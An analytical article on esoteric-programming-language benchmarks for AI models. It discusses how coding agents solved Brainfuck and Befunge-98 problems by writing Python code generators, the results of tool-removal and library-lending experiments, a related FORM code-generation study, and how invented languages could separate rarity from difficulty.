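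A generator like this records each cell's name and the pointer's position, details that are easy to lose track of in raw Brainfuck. If the pointer is at cell 3 and the digit to carry is in cell 10, a call such as `move_to("carry")` prints seven `>` symbols. Other functions copy a number, compare two numbers or add them digit by digit. When the output is wrong, the agent corrects the Python function and generates the whole program again.

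To measure how much this helped, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write the target language directly. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Befunge-98 scores also dropped sharply. Writing the generators in Python rather than another language made little difference. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript generators and 79 with Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 and 55.

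Losing generators explains only part of the drop. To enforce the rule, the researchers also removed the agents' command line, which an agent could have used to count symbols or run a batch of tests. A cleaner experiment would keep the command line and reject only generated code.

GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, so its Brainfuck results can be lined up:

| Conditions | Brainfuck problems solved by GPT-5.4 xhigh |
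|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 2 of 80 |
| Up to five revisions after seeing test results | 5 of 80 |
| Agent with an interpreter, but no generators or command line | 29 of 80 |
| Agent with all its tools | 79 of 80 |

Several things change at once in each row. For example, the June study's Brainfuck guide added a list of useful code patterns. But knowing more about the tests can't explain the improvement, because in the second row the model saw each test's input and expected output after a failed attempt, while the agents never did.

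### Lending the toolkit to weaker agents

The weaker agents could have failed because they didn't come up with the idea of using a generator or because they couldn't build one. To test this, Sharma and colleagues first gave three agents written advice, drawn from Opus 4.6's sessions, to write a generator, build reusable parts and test everything locally. Then they added a small library of working code from the strong agents' sessions. The library had code for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, as well as a Befunge-98 simulator, but no solutions to benchmark problems.

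The number of problems solved out of 80 was:

| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made little difference. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's Brainfuck score, so it had lacked working code rather than the idea. Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the library, and its scores stayed near the bottom whether it could run the interpreter three times per problem or without limit.

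The library probably helped more here than it would elsewhere, because it came from sessions on these same 80 problems and so contained the operations they need. Testing it on new problems would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### What the low scores had measured

The March project page of *EsoLang-Bench* described the failures above the easy level as a "hard ceiling on current reasoning capabilities". The June results rule out such a ceiling for GPT-5.4. Without tools it solved nothing above the easy level, and with them it solved all but one problem in four languages. Its low scores without tools measured whether it could write a correct program in an awkward language with almost no chance to test it.

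Even Haiku 4.5's failures are weak evidence of whether it can find the algorithms. It solved only 4 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, but 65 of the same 80 in Whitespace. So for at least 61 of the problems it failed in Brainfuck, it could find an algorithm and write it in Whitespace, which is also an unfamiliar language.

Tools alone didn't raise the scores. In a test of two coding agents reported on the March project page, the better one, Codex, solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. Three months later, GPT-5.4 running in Codex solved 98.8%. Differences in the model, the instructions and the session rules could all have contributed. A score in an unfamiliar language therefore measures a particular combination of model and harness, and evaluators should publish it with the guide, the tools and the number of attempts.

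### Whether going through Python counts as reasoning

A sceptic could say that the agents passed by avoiding the test, since they used Python and the problems were set in Brainfuck to prevent that. They may have recalled the algorithms in Python, where they have seen them many times, and used a program to handle the Brainfuck.

But the agent had to write that program. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and none of them adds or compares two numbers, so the agent had to build these operations from the commands and make them work together. If it derived them from the rules in the guide, it was reasoning. Human programmers work in much the same way. Few write a processor's instructions by hand, and those who write compilers, which translate ordinary code into such instructions, usually have to understand both languages well.

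The agent could also have recalled parts of the generator. The guide supplied short patterns for moving and copying a number, and hobbyists have published compilers that produce Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the closed models' training data, and they don't claim that the languages were entirely new to those models.

The agents most likely did both, relying on familiar Python for the algorithm and reasoning about the rules to translate it. An evaluator could test the reasoning by changing the rules of Brainfuck, for example by swapping `+` and `-`, as researchers have done with operators in tracing tests. An agent that understands its generator would need to change only a few lines, while one that had copied a known compiler might take much longer to find out why its programs failed.

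Whether it matters that an agent generates the code through Python depends on the use. A company with its own configuration language would be happy for an agent to produce correct files this way. Someone who wants to know whether a model can review a short piece of unfamiliar code by reading it should look at results obtained without generators or an interpreter.

### Whether the languages are simply too hard

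Brainfuck was designed to be difficult. A good programmer who had never seen it would also fail most of these problems in a single attempt without running any code, and that failure would not show that the programmer had memorised Python. The benchmark has no human scores for comparison. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only the guide and an interpreter, which shows that the guide contains enough information, but the interpreter let that researcher test and correct each program.

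The revised paper replies that difficulty alone doesn't reduce models' scores to single figures. Models have solved olympiad problems and open problems in mathematics, and they write good code in Rust, which is less common than Python. In another study, models' ability to recognise a certain type of mathematical function declined gradually as the functions became more deeply nested, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore attributes the collapse to the combination of difficulty and scarce training data.

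This reply is only partly convincing, because tasks can be hard in different ways. A model can be excellent at proofs and still lose its place in 24,500 characters of `<` and `>`. Rust is less common than Python, but it has variables, functions and ordinary arithmetic, so testing models on Rust doesn't show how they perform without these features.

Scarcity doesn't predict the scores well either. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace (86 compared with 125), yet without tools the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. The languages' features may explain the difference. In Befunge-98, the five-character program `&&+.@` reads two numbers, adds them and prints the result, although it also prints a trailing space that would make it fail an exact comparison with the expected output.

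The revised paper acknowledges that its evidence doesn't prove scarcity is the cause. Languages that are rare but less awkward provide a better test. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), a workshop paper, compared ordinary prompting with coding agents on four rare languages, including Pyth and Minipy, which derive from Python. Pyth replaces common Python operations with single characters, so `+QE` adds two numbers entered on separate lines. A model has to learn new symbols, but it doesn't have to rebuild addition. Failures in Pyth would therefore be stronger evidence of the effect of unfamiliarity than failures in Brainfuck are.

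### FORM, a rare language that people use

FORM is a better test of the objection because its inventor designed it for practical use. Particle physicists use it to process algebraic expressions that can have billions of terms. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) tested open models on four sets of FORM tasks, with one attempt at each task.

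Without documentation, none of the models tested wrote a FORM program that ran for any of 100 instructions. Four models also attempted 44 tutorial exercises, and none of their programs ran. But FORM wasn't completely unfamiliar to the models. On a third set, with more self-contained problems, the three best models solved seven, eight and nine of the 22 tasks that had a definite answer.

On the 100 instructions, adding about 6,000 characters of a syntax guide raised the share of programs that ran without error from 0% to 65% for GLM-5.3, the best of these models. On a fourth set of 664 tasks with fixed answers, GLM-5.2 gave the right output for 75.5% with the guide. Much of the failure without the guide therefore came from not knowing the syntax.

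The models that attempted Brainfuck also had a guide, but it helped them far less. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and models, but it suggests that unfamiliarity explains more of the difficulty in FORM than in Brainfuck, where much of the difficulty comes from the lack of basic operations.

Chargeishvili also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 4,633 FORM examples. Without the guide, its score on the 664 tasks rose from 0% to 97.7%, while its HumanEval score barely changed, from 63.4% to 62.8%. Training on a language can thus greatly raise a model's scores in that language without making it better at programming in general. However, many of the training examples were of the same type as the test tasks. On the tutorial exercises, the trained model wrote 19 programs that ran but solved only 6 of the 41 exercises with checkable output, even though its training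 data included 43 other programs from the same tutorial. GLM-5.2 solved 9 with the guide.

Many of the 100 instructions left out details that determine the expected output, such as which term to extract. SWE-bench has the same problem. When Chargeishvili checked the output instead of just whether the program ran, GLM-5.3 passed 5 of 89 tasks. Some of the failed programs may have been correct under a reasonable reading of the instruction.

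Chargeishvili deliberately tested single attempts because results from coding agents depend heavily on the prompt and tools, vary from run to run, and reflect a model's skill with tools as much as its knowledge of the language. Sharma and colleagues chose agents because those are what people use. Both choices are reasonable. A single attempt tests knowledge of the language more directly, but an agent's score is a better guide to whether the work will get done.

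### Inventing a language as a control

An evaluator using existing languages can't separate a language's rarity from its difficulty, because both are already fixed. Inventing a language lets the evaluator vary them independently.

One way is to write four versions of the same problems. The first uses ordinary Python. The second keeps Python's operations but gives them invented names and symbols. The third keeps Python's spelling but allows only eight functions that do what Brainfuck's commands do, such as `right()` and `add_one()`. The fourth combines the invented spelling with the eight operations. Suppose a model without tools gets these scores:

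| | Ordinary operations | Only eight basic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Python spelling | 100% | 35% |
| Invented spelling | 85% | 20% |

In this made-up example, the new spelling lowers the score by 15 points and restricting the operations lowers it by 65, and each effect is the same size with or without the other. Most of the difficulty would then come from the restricted operations rather than from unfamiliarity. If the numbers were reversed, the claim that models depend on familiar languages would be much stronger.

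An evaluator could also invent a small language and vary how much of it models see in training, as the revised paper suggests. Chargeishvili did something similar with FORM. On an earlier version of the 100 instructions, the share of programs that ran rose from 0% to 76.2% after training on a quarter of the examples, and to 84.2% after training on all of them. Using an invented language instead would ensure that the model had never seen the language before the experiment.

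A model may still have a head start in a new language, because the rules will resemble those of older languages. The interpreter and guide will also be new and may contain mistakes, which would look like failures of reasoning. Even for existing languages, sources can disagree about what is valid. The revised *EsoLang-Bench* paper prints a Shakespeare program, described as checked, that contains the line "You are 72." The guide in the June study lists that same line as invalid. Before testing any models, an evaluator should have a programmer solve some of the problems using only the guide, and run the solutions.

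Like any public test, an invented language needs regular replacement. The revised paper describes plans for a private set of problems that would include little-known or newly created languages, with new problems every six months. Generating a new spelling for each evaluation would take less work, because a program can translate the existing tests and solutions.
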